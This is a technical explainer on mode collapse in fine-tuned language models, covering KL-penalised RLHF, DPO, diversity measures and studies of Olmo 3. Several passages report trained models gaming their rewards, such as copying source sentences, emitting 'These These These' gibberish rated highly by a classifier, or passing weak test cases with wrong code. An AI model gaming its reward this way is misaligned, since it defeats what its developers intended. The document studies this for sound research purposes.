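# Preventing mode collapse in fine-tuned language models by regularizing the distribution of responses

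## Fine-tuning, rewards and the reference model

Mode collapse is the concentration of a language model's output on a few kinds of response when many would be acceptable. It often appears after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, a summarizer or a solver of mathematics problems. To prevent it, researchers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's probability distribution over whole responses moves away from the one it had before fine-tuning. They mostly measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, comparing the model with a frozen copy of its earlier version, called the reference model. The penalty is a form of response-level regularization because it limits change in what the model writes and does not directly limit change in its weights.

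### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The LLaMA models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). Given a prompt and the tokens produced so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program draws the next token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker. The response is the sequence of drawn tokens, from the first to that marker.

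The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the text before it. With x for the prompt and y for a response of T tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.36. A response of a hundred tokens at 0.5 each has probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Because longer responses have such small probabilities, programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs* that this is numerically stable and easier to differentiate. Small changes in token probabilities also compound. If training raises each of those hundred tokens from 0.5 to 0.6, the response becomes about 80 million times more probable.

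A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. This distribution is called a policy, written π, a term from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Chaudhari and colleagues treat the next token as the action, and the prompt plus the tokens already written as the situation in which the policy acts. For questions about collapse, it is often simpler to treat the entire response as a single action.

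### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a large corpus, which is different from doing what a user wants. For many tasks, nobody can write down what the user wants as a training target. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a request for something funny. Developers instead train the model with examples, scores or comparisons.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models supply good responses, and training raises the log-probability of each response token given the prompt. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but computed only over the response tokens. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

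In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses. A reward function r(x, y) gives each response a number, and an algorithm, in much of this work proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the policy as it currently stands. The number usually arrives once, at the end of the response, with no label to say which tokens earned it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers two summaries of a Reddit post, asked which was better, and fitted the network so that

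P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two summaries have equal scores, the predicted chance that the labeller picks either one is 50%. If one scores two points higher, the predicted chance that the labeller picks it is 88%. These predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

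Direct training on preference pairs takes the same comparisons and skips both the reward model and the sampling. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

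Here π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, so it already includes the reference model and needs no separate penalty term.

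### The reward as a proxy

A reward is useful for training because a machine can compute it quickly and repeatedly, which is seldom true of what people actually want. Earlier work on summarisation often used ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with a human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues call it a rough proxy for quality and list earlier studies in which it correlated poorly with human judgement. A reward model trained on comparisons comes closer, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that it is still a proxy because it fits the feedback imperfectly, can be fooled by some inputs, and depends on who did the labelling.

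Human labels can reward the wrong behaviour even when the reward model fits them well. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarisers on 60,000 human comparisons. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. But the models were mostly copying. They took 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries, and 98% in the news summaries, whole from the source text. Copied sentences are usually true and easy to check, and the researchers concluded that hurried labellers had rewarded copying rather than the kind of quality the researchers intended.

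Rules written as code also have loopholes. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) rewarded a network for writing strings that encode drug-like molecules. The network could score well by repeatedly producing the single-letter molecule "N" or by producing a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties against both. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a run of unit tests, so it avoids the errors of a learned reward model. But an incorrect solution can still pass the check, for instance when a program's test cases are weak (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). A check on the final answer alone also gives full reward to a correct number reached by bad reasoning.

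### What maximising the reward does to variety

Suppose the reward were flawless. Maximising it could still destroy variety, for a simple arithmetical reason. The expected reward of a policy on a prompt is

Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y

which is a weighted average of scores. No weighted average exceeds its largest entry, and putting all the weight on that entry reaches the maximum. If three good responses score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, a policy that spreads itself evenly over them earns 0.99 and a policy that always gives the first earns 1.00. A gap of 0.01, which in a learned reward model may be pure noise, is enough to make the repetitive policy optimal. If several responses tie for the top score, any division of probability among them is equally good, including a division that leaves all but one with nothing.

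Korbak and colleagues distinguish mode collapse from the problem of bad rewards. They write that nobody would want a model that generates only the top response, even when that response is the best. They concede in a footnote that someone who asks for a translation may care only about the single best one. They reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. The first reason seems to me the stronger, but neither establishes how much variety a given task needs.

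Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue excerpts from novels, rewarding it with a classifier that recognises positive reviews and leaving out the penalty for departing from the reference model. On three unrelated excerpts, the trained model produced the same string each time, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness made the output slightly more varied, but it was still gibberish.

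### Entropy and KL divergence

The randomness in that bonus is entropy, the average surprise of a draw from a distribution:

H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always gives one response has entropy 0, and a policy that picks evenly among N responses has entropy log N. The entropy bonus had a target of 30 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about ten trillion texts. Entropy doesn't depend on which texts they are, so an even choice among ten trillion nonsensical texts has the same entropy as one among ten trillion sensible sentences.

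KL divergence brings in a second distribution:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

In words, draw responses from p, note for each the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under p than under q, and take the average. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order. Take a prompt with two possible responses, a reference model that gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and a policy that has moved to (0.9, 0.1):

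KL(policy || reference) = 0.9 log (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

KL(reference || policy) = 0.5 log (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log (0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The first order, KL(policy || reference), is the reverse KL, and the second is the forward KL. If the policy gives the second response zero probability, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, while the forward KL becomes infinite.

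The standard penalty uses the reverse KL. Training maximises

expected reward − β KL(π || π_ref)

where β, the penalty strength, sets how much reward must justify a given departure from the reference model. In practice Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from the reward of each sampled response, which on average comes to the same thing. Gibberish is expensive under this rule. If the reference model gives a string a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ and the policy produces it nearly always, the deduction is about 100β.

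### From melodies to verifiable rewards

The idea comes from control theory, where Todorov, Kappen and others had studied agents that pursue a reward but are penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to a neural network pretrained on 30,000 songs to write melodies. They froze a copy, then rewarded the network for following rules of music theory while penalising divergence from the copy. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison network trained on the rules alone diverged so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices, and 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of its stories. Stiennon and colleagues scaled it up a year later. Labellers preferred summaries from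 the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times its size.

*Tulu 3* (2024) later gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards its name. It kept the old objective of reward minus β times the KL divergence, with a reward of 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1 among the systems trained with verifiable rewards. Lambert reports in *Regularization* that the KL penalty remains the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, but in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that many recipes for reasoning models and agents now leave it out.

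Developers have given different reasons for using the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to deter the policy from collapsing to a single mode and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training. Jaques and colleagues wanted to stop reinforcement learning from overwriting what the network had learned from data. These reasons concern three separate harms. Mode collapse is a loss of variety, and it can occur even with a perfect reward. Overoptimization is a rise in the proxy reward while true quality falls. It can occur without full collapse, as when Ziegler and colleagues got gibberish with their entropy bonus. Forgetting is a loss of ability on tasks other than the one being trained, and it can occur while the model improves on that task. The distinctions are not always clear in practice. In *Tulu 3*, policies that moved further from the starting model typically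 had lower average scores across all evaluations. The paper classifies this as overoptimization, although a decline on tasks outside the training set is closer to forgetting.

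## What mode collapse is and how it is measured

Mode collapse occurs when a model's responses concentrate on a few of many acceptable kinds. To detect it, a researcher has to decide which differences between texts make them different kinds of response, and which kinds are acceptable. The researcher also needs a comparison distribution, usually from the reference model or a human population, to set how much spread to expect. For example, a policy that answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time is too narrow if people split evenly on the question, but about right if 90% of them say yes.

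*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines mode collapse more loosely, as convergence to a low-entropy distribution over a small, high-scoring region, with a loss of diversity and generalisation. Those changes often occur together, but each can occur without the others. The paper is right that scores for single responses cannot reveal collapse, since sixteen copies of one good answer would all score well.

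### Changes that resemble collapse

Training should remove wrong answers, which narrows the distribution of responses. Suppose a reference model solves a quadratic equation by factoring with probability 0.3 and by the quadratic formula with probability 0.2, and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over five wrong answers. Its entropy is 1.83 nats. If training removes the errors and keeps the ratio between the two methods, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy falls to 0.67 nats. The result is the filtered model, meaning the reference model restricted to correct responses with their relative probabilities unchanged. It keeps both correct methods, even though its entropy is more than 60% lower. By contrast, a policy that always factors has collapsed, at least if the method matters. For tasks with checkable answers, the useful comparison is therefore between the correct responses before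 and after training.

Token entropy, the average randomness of the next-token choice, is also an unreliable sign of mode collapse. A model could choose evenly among eight opening words and then continue each story for 99 tokens with no randomness. Its average token entropy would be only 0.02 nats, yet it would write eight different stories. Another model could choose between two synonyms at each of ten places and produce 1,024 different texts with the same content. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of whole outputs and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

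One response per prompt is enough to detect forgetting, provided that the prompts come from tasks outside the training set, but detecting collapse requires comparing several responses to the same prompt. Forgetting can occur without collapse, as when a model can no longer write French but still writes many different English stories.

### Which differences count

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) counts two responses as different when a user would find the difference meaningful for the task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so if responses name different countries, some are wrong, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. For stories, a different plot or genre counts as a difference, but swapping synonyms does not.

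Mathematics problems are harder to classify because they often have one correct answer but several valid methods. For example, a solver can find that 196 has nine divisors by listing them, or by factoring 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3. A policy that always answers nine has not collapsed in its answers, but it has collapsed in its methods if it always lists the divisors. This matters to a student who asks for a second explanation, but not to a user who wants only the number.

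To check their account, Jain and colleagues had 22 people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. Half saw only a general definition of a meaningful difference, and the other half saw a criterion for each type of task, but the two groups' majority labels correlated at 0.90. Word overlap correlated with the first group's labels at 0.63, embedding distance at 0.78, and the judgments of language models given the criterion for each task at 0.90 to 0.94. They left out mathematics problems because the labellers lacked the training to judge them, so the study gives no evidence on different proofs of the same result.

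The same researchers also asked models for varied responses. When given a general request for different answers to questions with only one correct answer, the models produced two distinct answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong. For mathematics problems, asking specifically for different solution strategies produced two or three among five responses, which a general request had not done. The models could still use other methods, although they seldom did so unprompted.

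### Four measures

The collision probability is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide:

C(π) = Σ π(y | x)², summed over all responses y

An even choice among N responses gives 1/N, so 1/C works as an effective number of responses. Two responses at (0.5, 0.5) have C = 0.5 and an effective number of 2. At (0.9, 0.1), C rises to 0.82 and the effective number drops to 1.2. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, divide the model's collision probability by that of the population it should imitate:

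R = C(model) / C(target)

A collision ratio R above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much, and an R below 1 means that it varies too much. If the population's answers are split (0.5, 0.5) and the model's are split (0.9, 0.1), R is 1.64. Long texts almost never match word for word, so the researchers instead score the similarity of each pair between 0 and 1 and average the scores. R compares only the amount of repetition, so it is exactly 1 if 70% of a population says yes and the model says no 70% of the time.

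Embedding distance is more common for free text. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, averaged over all pairs of responses. It is 0 when all the vectors point the same way. The average does not show how the responses group together. A set of sixteen responses made up of eight copies each of two unrelated texts has a mean distance of 0.53, the same as a set of sixteen different texts in which every pair is 0.53 apart.

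The Vendi score separates these two cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, place the pairwise similarities of n texts in an n-by-n matrix, divide it by n and take its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1:

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is an effective number of dissimilar texts. It ranges from 1, when all n texts are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. The set with two texts scores 2.0, and the evenly spaced set scores 7.7. The score cannot exceed the number of samples, so sixteen responses can show at most sixteen kinds.

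These effective numbers depend on the formula and on how the researcher groups the texts, so only scores from the same procedure are comparable. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to a family of scores, whose order-2 member corresponds to 1/C. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), 73 website designs count as 12.0 effective designs by the order-2 score, but as 6.0 or 8.0 when the researchers first sort them into types.

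Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose variety they controlled. On Wikipedia sentences, mean pairwise distance ranked the collections less reliably than the Vendi score did, and its performance changed with the embedding model. They advise against using mean pairwise distance. But their collections held 10,000 items each, and the measures may rank differently on sixteen responses to one prompt.

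When responses can be checked automatically, researchers can compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct, with pass@1. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose two policies have a pass@1 of 50%. The first solves every problem half the time, and the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With sixteen attempts, the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. When training raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k, common successes have become more reliable and rare successes have become rarer. Some penalties reduce this effect. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, since a policy that writes the same valid proof sixteen times has a perfect pass@16.

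### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, applied several of these measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint, or saved copy, for each stage of training. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured only the final answers, not the reasoning that some models write first.

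All the models start from the same base model. The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same kinds of stages with data from more sources. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

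| Line | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective kinds of response in the base model to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On story prompts, the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model but wrote more similar stories. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge still preferred the final model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

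Karouzos and colleagues link where variety is lost to the training data, since examples from only two teachers cover a narrow range. The comparison between Think and Instruct is confounded because Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already collapsed. Instruct's −38 is the loss that remained after new data restored part of the variety, a median of 40% of what the Think stage had removed. That recovery is some evidence that broader data helps, though any further training on different examples might have had a similar effect.

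None of these reinforcement learning stages used a KL penalty, so the 93% figure shows that a model can keep its variety without one. But most of the RL-Zero models had also changed much less than Instruct and Think, and a model that has learned little about a task has had little reason to lose variety on it. These RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. On story prompts, the judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time. The type of reward made some difference. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

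To test whether writing out the reasoning makes the answers uniform, the researchers also forced the Think models to answer immediately. They report that this lowered accuracy without restoring variety, but in their own results for summarising Reddit posts, embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries' win rate against the reference summaries also fell from 38% to 13%, so the added variety may consist largely of poor summaries.

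### Removed errors and real narrowing

To separate real narrowing from the removal of errors, Karouzos and colleagues computed embedding distance twice for the six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 responses and once over only the correct ones. The part of the drop in distance that remains among correct responses is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the removal of errors. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained. The share was 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for the HumanEval programming problems. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, the paper's text gives 38%, but the distances in its appendix imply 62% to 65% for the finished models. The shares for real narrowing and error removal may be swapped in the text.

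This split depends on which problems a model can solve. Distance among correct responses can only be measured on problems where the model gives at least two, so a weak model is measured mainly on easy problems. According to the paper's pass@k figures, the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems in 16 attempts, so it is a poor baseline for variety among correct programs. The comparison is more reliable on the math problems in GSM8K, where the base model gave about 8.5 correct responses per problem with 1.7 effective kinds among them, and the Think model gave about 15 with 1.3. Variety among correct responses did fall, but it was already low in the base model.

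Loss of variety affects methods that rely on repeated sampling, such as majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most frequent. Majority voting raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, although Think had little room left to improve. A more informative comparison is between one RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning, which both scored about 49% on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model had twice as much variety among its correct answers, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the Think model. On HumanEval, Instruct scored lower than Think at pass@1 (81.2% against 87.7%) but higher at pass@16 (98.2% against 95.7%).

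### Measuring against a human population

The Olmo 3 study uses the base model as its standard, but a base model may not have the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with people to test whether supervised fine-tuning on human responses makes a model too narrow. They found that a fine-tuned model can have either too little variety or too much.

Their explanation starts from the squares in the collision probability. Let p be the true probabilities and b the average error of the fitted model in each of them, taken over many repetitions of the training. Then

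average R − 1 = (variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b) / C(p)

The variance measures how much the fitted probabilities change from one repetition to the next, and it always raises R. If the truth is (0.5, 0.5) and training gives (0.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7) equally often, the model is right on average, but each fitted model has a collision probability of 0.58 and an R of 1.16. The last term can be negative and can outweigh the others. For example, when the truth is (0.9, 0.1) and the model has barely moved from an even split, R is 0.61. The researchers trained 100 small networks at each of 100 sample sizes on an artificial language with known probabilities, then did the same for a second language. The first language gave errors in both directions.

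The survey experiment used four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers from the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but a small amount of training worsened its ratio to as much as 2.22 on the General Social Survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, the ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every combination of model and survey.

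Answers can vary in the wrong way even when R is 1, so the researchers also compared the probabilities themselves. The median total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between model and human probabilities, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. These figures include people whose answers were in the training data. For respondents held out of both training and validation, the median R ended between 1.03 and 1.08.

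The second experiment with human data used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. The researchers sampled 32 programs per problem and measured similarity by the number of edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree into another's. Before fine-tuning, two models were too varied and two too repetitive. After training on all the data, the median ratios for the same problems moved from 0.74 to 0.92, from 0.84 to 1.00, from 1.04 to 0.97 and from 1.64 to 0.97. The measure excludes programs that do not parse as valid Python. For the model that started at 0.84, only 13.5% of programs parsed before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7% afterwards, so its starting ratio describes a small and unusual part of its output.

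In both experiments, the extra data came from the same population the models were compared with. Further training on a narrow source would instead move a model towards that source, as happened in the supervised stage of the Think line. The resulting loss of diversity should be addressed in the design of supervised training.

### What KL divergence guarantees about variety

Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the collision gap, the difference between the two collision probabilities:

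|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target || model)

The collision probability is the average similarity of two independent responses. Because similarity lies between 0 and 1, the collision probabilities of two models differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the pair distributions. A pair of independent responses has twice the KL divergence of a single response, so the limit equals the square root of the single-response KL. Total variation is symmetric, so the argument also works with KL(model || target), and the target can be the reference model. For the policy at (0.9, 0.1) and the reference at (0.5, 0.5), the collision probabilities differ by 0.32, and the reverse KL of 0.37 nats gives a limit of 0.61.

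The collision gap cannot exceed 1, because both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The limit reaches 1 at a KL divergence of one nat, so above that it does not restrict the gap. Complete collapse is possible just past this point. For example, if the reference model divides its probability evenly among three responses and the policy always gives one of them, the reverse KL is log 3, or 1.10 nats.

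The divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so long responses easily exceed one nat. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches one nat after 100 tokens. CodeNet programs can run to hundreds of tokens, and Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not informative for them. The bound can also be weak below one nat. If the target spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses, its collision probability is 0.01. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1, so the model could still have a collision probability of 0.11 and an R of 11.

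## What a KL penalty on responses does

A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each nat of divergence, rather than limiting the divergence. We can calculate exactly which policy maximizes this penalized objective, and so how much variety the objective favours.

### The best-scoring policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective gives a policy π the score

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log (π(y) / π_ref(y))

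with both sums over all responses y. The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is KL(policy || reference). Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log ( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z, which is finite as long as the rewards have an upper limit. Dividing by Z turns the terms into a probability distribution, the target distribution:

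π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z π*(y) for the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second lowers the score unless π and π* are identical. The target distribution π* is therefore the unique maximiser, with a score of β log Z. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that any other policy scores exactly β KL(π || π*) lower. Maximising the penalised objective is therefore equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to the target, which is different from the reverse KL to the reference model used in the penalty.

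Real training averages J over many prompts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that this average separates by prompt, so each prompt has its own target. But one network has to approximate all the targets with the same weights.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the score to zero for every response. This derivation shows that at the optimum, r(y) − β log (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than another, moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would raise the score.

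Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), Todorov and Kappen derived it for control problems in the 2000s, Ziebart derived it for a uniform reference in 2010, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

### Five responses, three of them correct

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a prompt with five possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0. Restricting the reference model to the correct responses doubles their probabilities, which gives the filtered model (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The table compares the filtered model with other policies.

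| Policy | Expected reward | KL(policy \|\| reference), nats | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always response 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.770 | −1.303 |
| Always response 2 | 1 | 1.51 | 0.849 | −0.514 |
| Even split over the correct three | 1 | 0.75 | 0.925 | 0.255 |
| Filtered model | 1 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.307 |

Without a penalty, every policy that gives only correct responses scores 1. At β = 0.1, a policy that always gives response 1 scores 0.77 and the filtered model scores 0.93.

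The filtered model beats every other fully correct policy at any positive β. If the reference model is correct with probability A, a policy q that gives only correct responses satisfies

KL(q || reference) = KL(q || filtered model) + log (1/A)

Here A is 0.5, so a model that is always correct must have a KL divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. Only the filtered model reaches this minimum. The even split is more varied, with an entropy of 1.10 nats against 1.05, but it scores slightly lower.

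Stiennon and colleagues described the penalty as an entropy bonus, which is only part of what it does. Expanding the logarithm gives

−β KL(π || π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term rewards entropy, and the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Together they favour the reference model's distribution over a uniform one.

The exact optimum at β = 0.1 is very close to the filtered model. The formula multiplies the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so 99.995% of the probability goes to the three correct responses, still in the proportions 20 to 44 to 36. Each wrong response keeps about 0.002%. The reward minus the penalty is 0.931 for each of the five responses. At β = 1, the odds rise only by a factor of 2.7, and the optimum is correct 73% of the time. The filtered model then scores lower than the reference model, because the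 penalty for always being correct is larger than the reward gained.

As β approaches zero, the target distribution approaches the filtered model if rewards are tied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that when rewards differ, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring responses the reference model can produce.

### Why the penalty should prevent collapse

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) makes the common claim that the penalty keeps responses plausible under the reference model and so avoids mode collapse. The formula for the target supports a version of this claim, under some assumptions about the reference model, β and the training.

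The reference model must have full support, meaning every response has a probability above zero. An ordinary language model meets this condition because a softmax never produces an exact zero, but the condition fails if the program samples only from the most likely tokens at each step. With full support and finite rewards, every response, including harmful ones, also has a positive probability under the target, because the formula multiplies the reference probability only by positive numbers. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) observes that, once training is near the optimum, making bad outputs even rarer must lower the penalised score.

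β must be above zero, and its size matters a great deal. For two responses to the same prompt,

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

Equally rewarded responses therefore keep the same ratio they had in the reference model. For unequal rewards, suppose the three responses from the earlier example, which score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, are equally likely under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the target gives them probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. At β = 0.001, it gives the first one 99.995%, which is collapse in practice even though the other probabilities are not zero.

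The last premise is that training reaches the target. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a 124-million-parameter model, using a classifier of positive reviews as the reward. They estimated the target without training, by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r(y)/β). After two million training continuations, the trained policies still earned clearly less reward than the target at the same KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger divergences, because continuations with high enough reward were too rare among the samples.

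A policy can score close to the maximum and still be collapsed. In the five-response example, a policy that always gives response 2 is only 0.08 points below the maximum at β = 0.1. Its reverse KL to the target is 0.82 nats, which is the shortfall divided by β. The collision bound of Skobelev and colleagues relates the shortfall to variety: the collision probabilities of the policy and the target differ by at most √(shortfall/β). At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.001 limits the difference to 0.1, but a shortfall of 0.1 allows any difference. Some models cannot represent the target however long they train, and the best score they can reach may belong to a collapsed policy.

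If all the premises hold, the penalty prevents a complete collapse onto one response and preserves the reference model's balance among equally rewarded ones. It doesn't add variety, so if the reference model gives one of two equally rewarded answers 99 times as often as the other, the target does too. A penalty towards a model that supervised training has already narrowed, such as the Think model after its first stage, would preserve the narrow distribution.

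### The target as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for the target as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, a belief about which texts are likely before anyone considers the task, and the reward supplies the evidence. To make this exact, subtract a constant from the rewards so that none is above zero, which leaves the target unchanged, and treat exp(r(y)/β) as the probability that response y counts as good. Bayes' rule then gives

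P(y | good) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

which is the target distribution. In the five-response example at β = 0.1, the rewards become 0 for correct responses and −1 for wrong ones. A correct response then counts as good with certainty, and a wrong one with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. As β shrinks, that probability goes to zero, and the update becomes plain conditioning on correctness. The result is the filtered model.

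On this reading, training is variational inference, a standard technique that approximates a posterior with the closest distribution from some convenient family. Korbak and colleagues value this view because it separates choosing a target from approximating it, and either step can fail without the other. A program can also reach a target without training. If it samples from the reference model until it gets a correct response, its output follows the filtered model exactly. This takes two attempts on average in the five-response example, but a thousand for a problem that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts.

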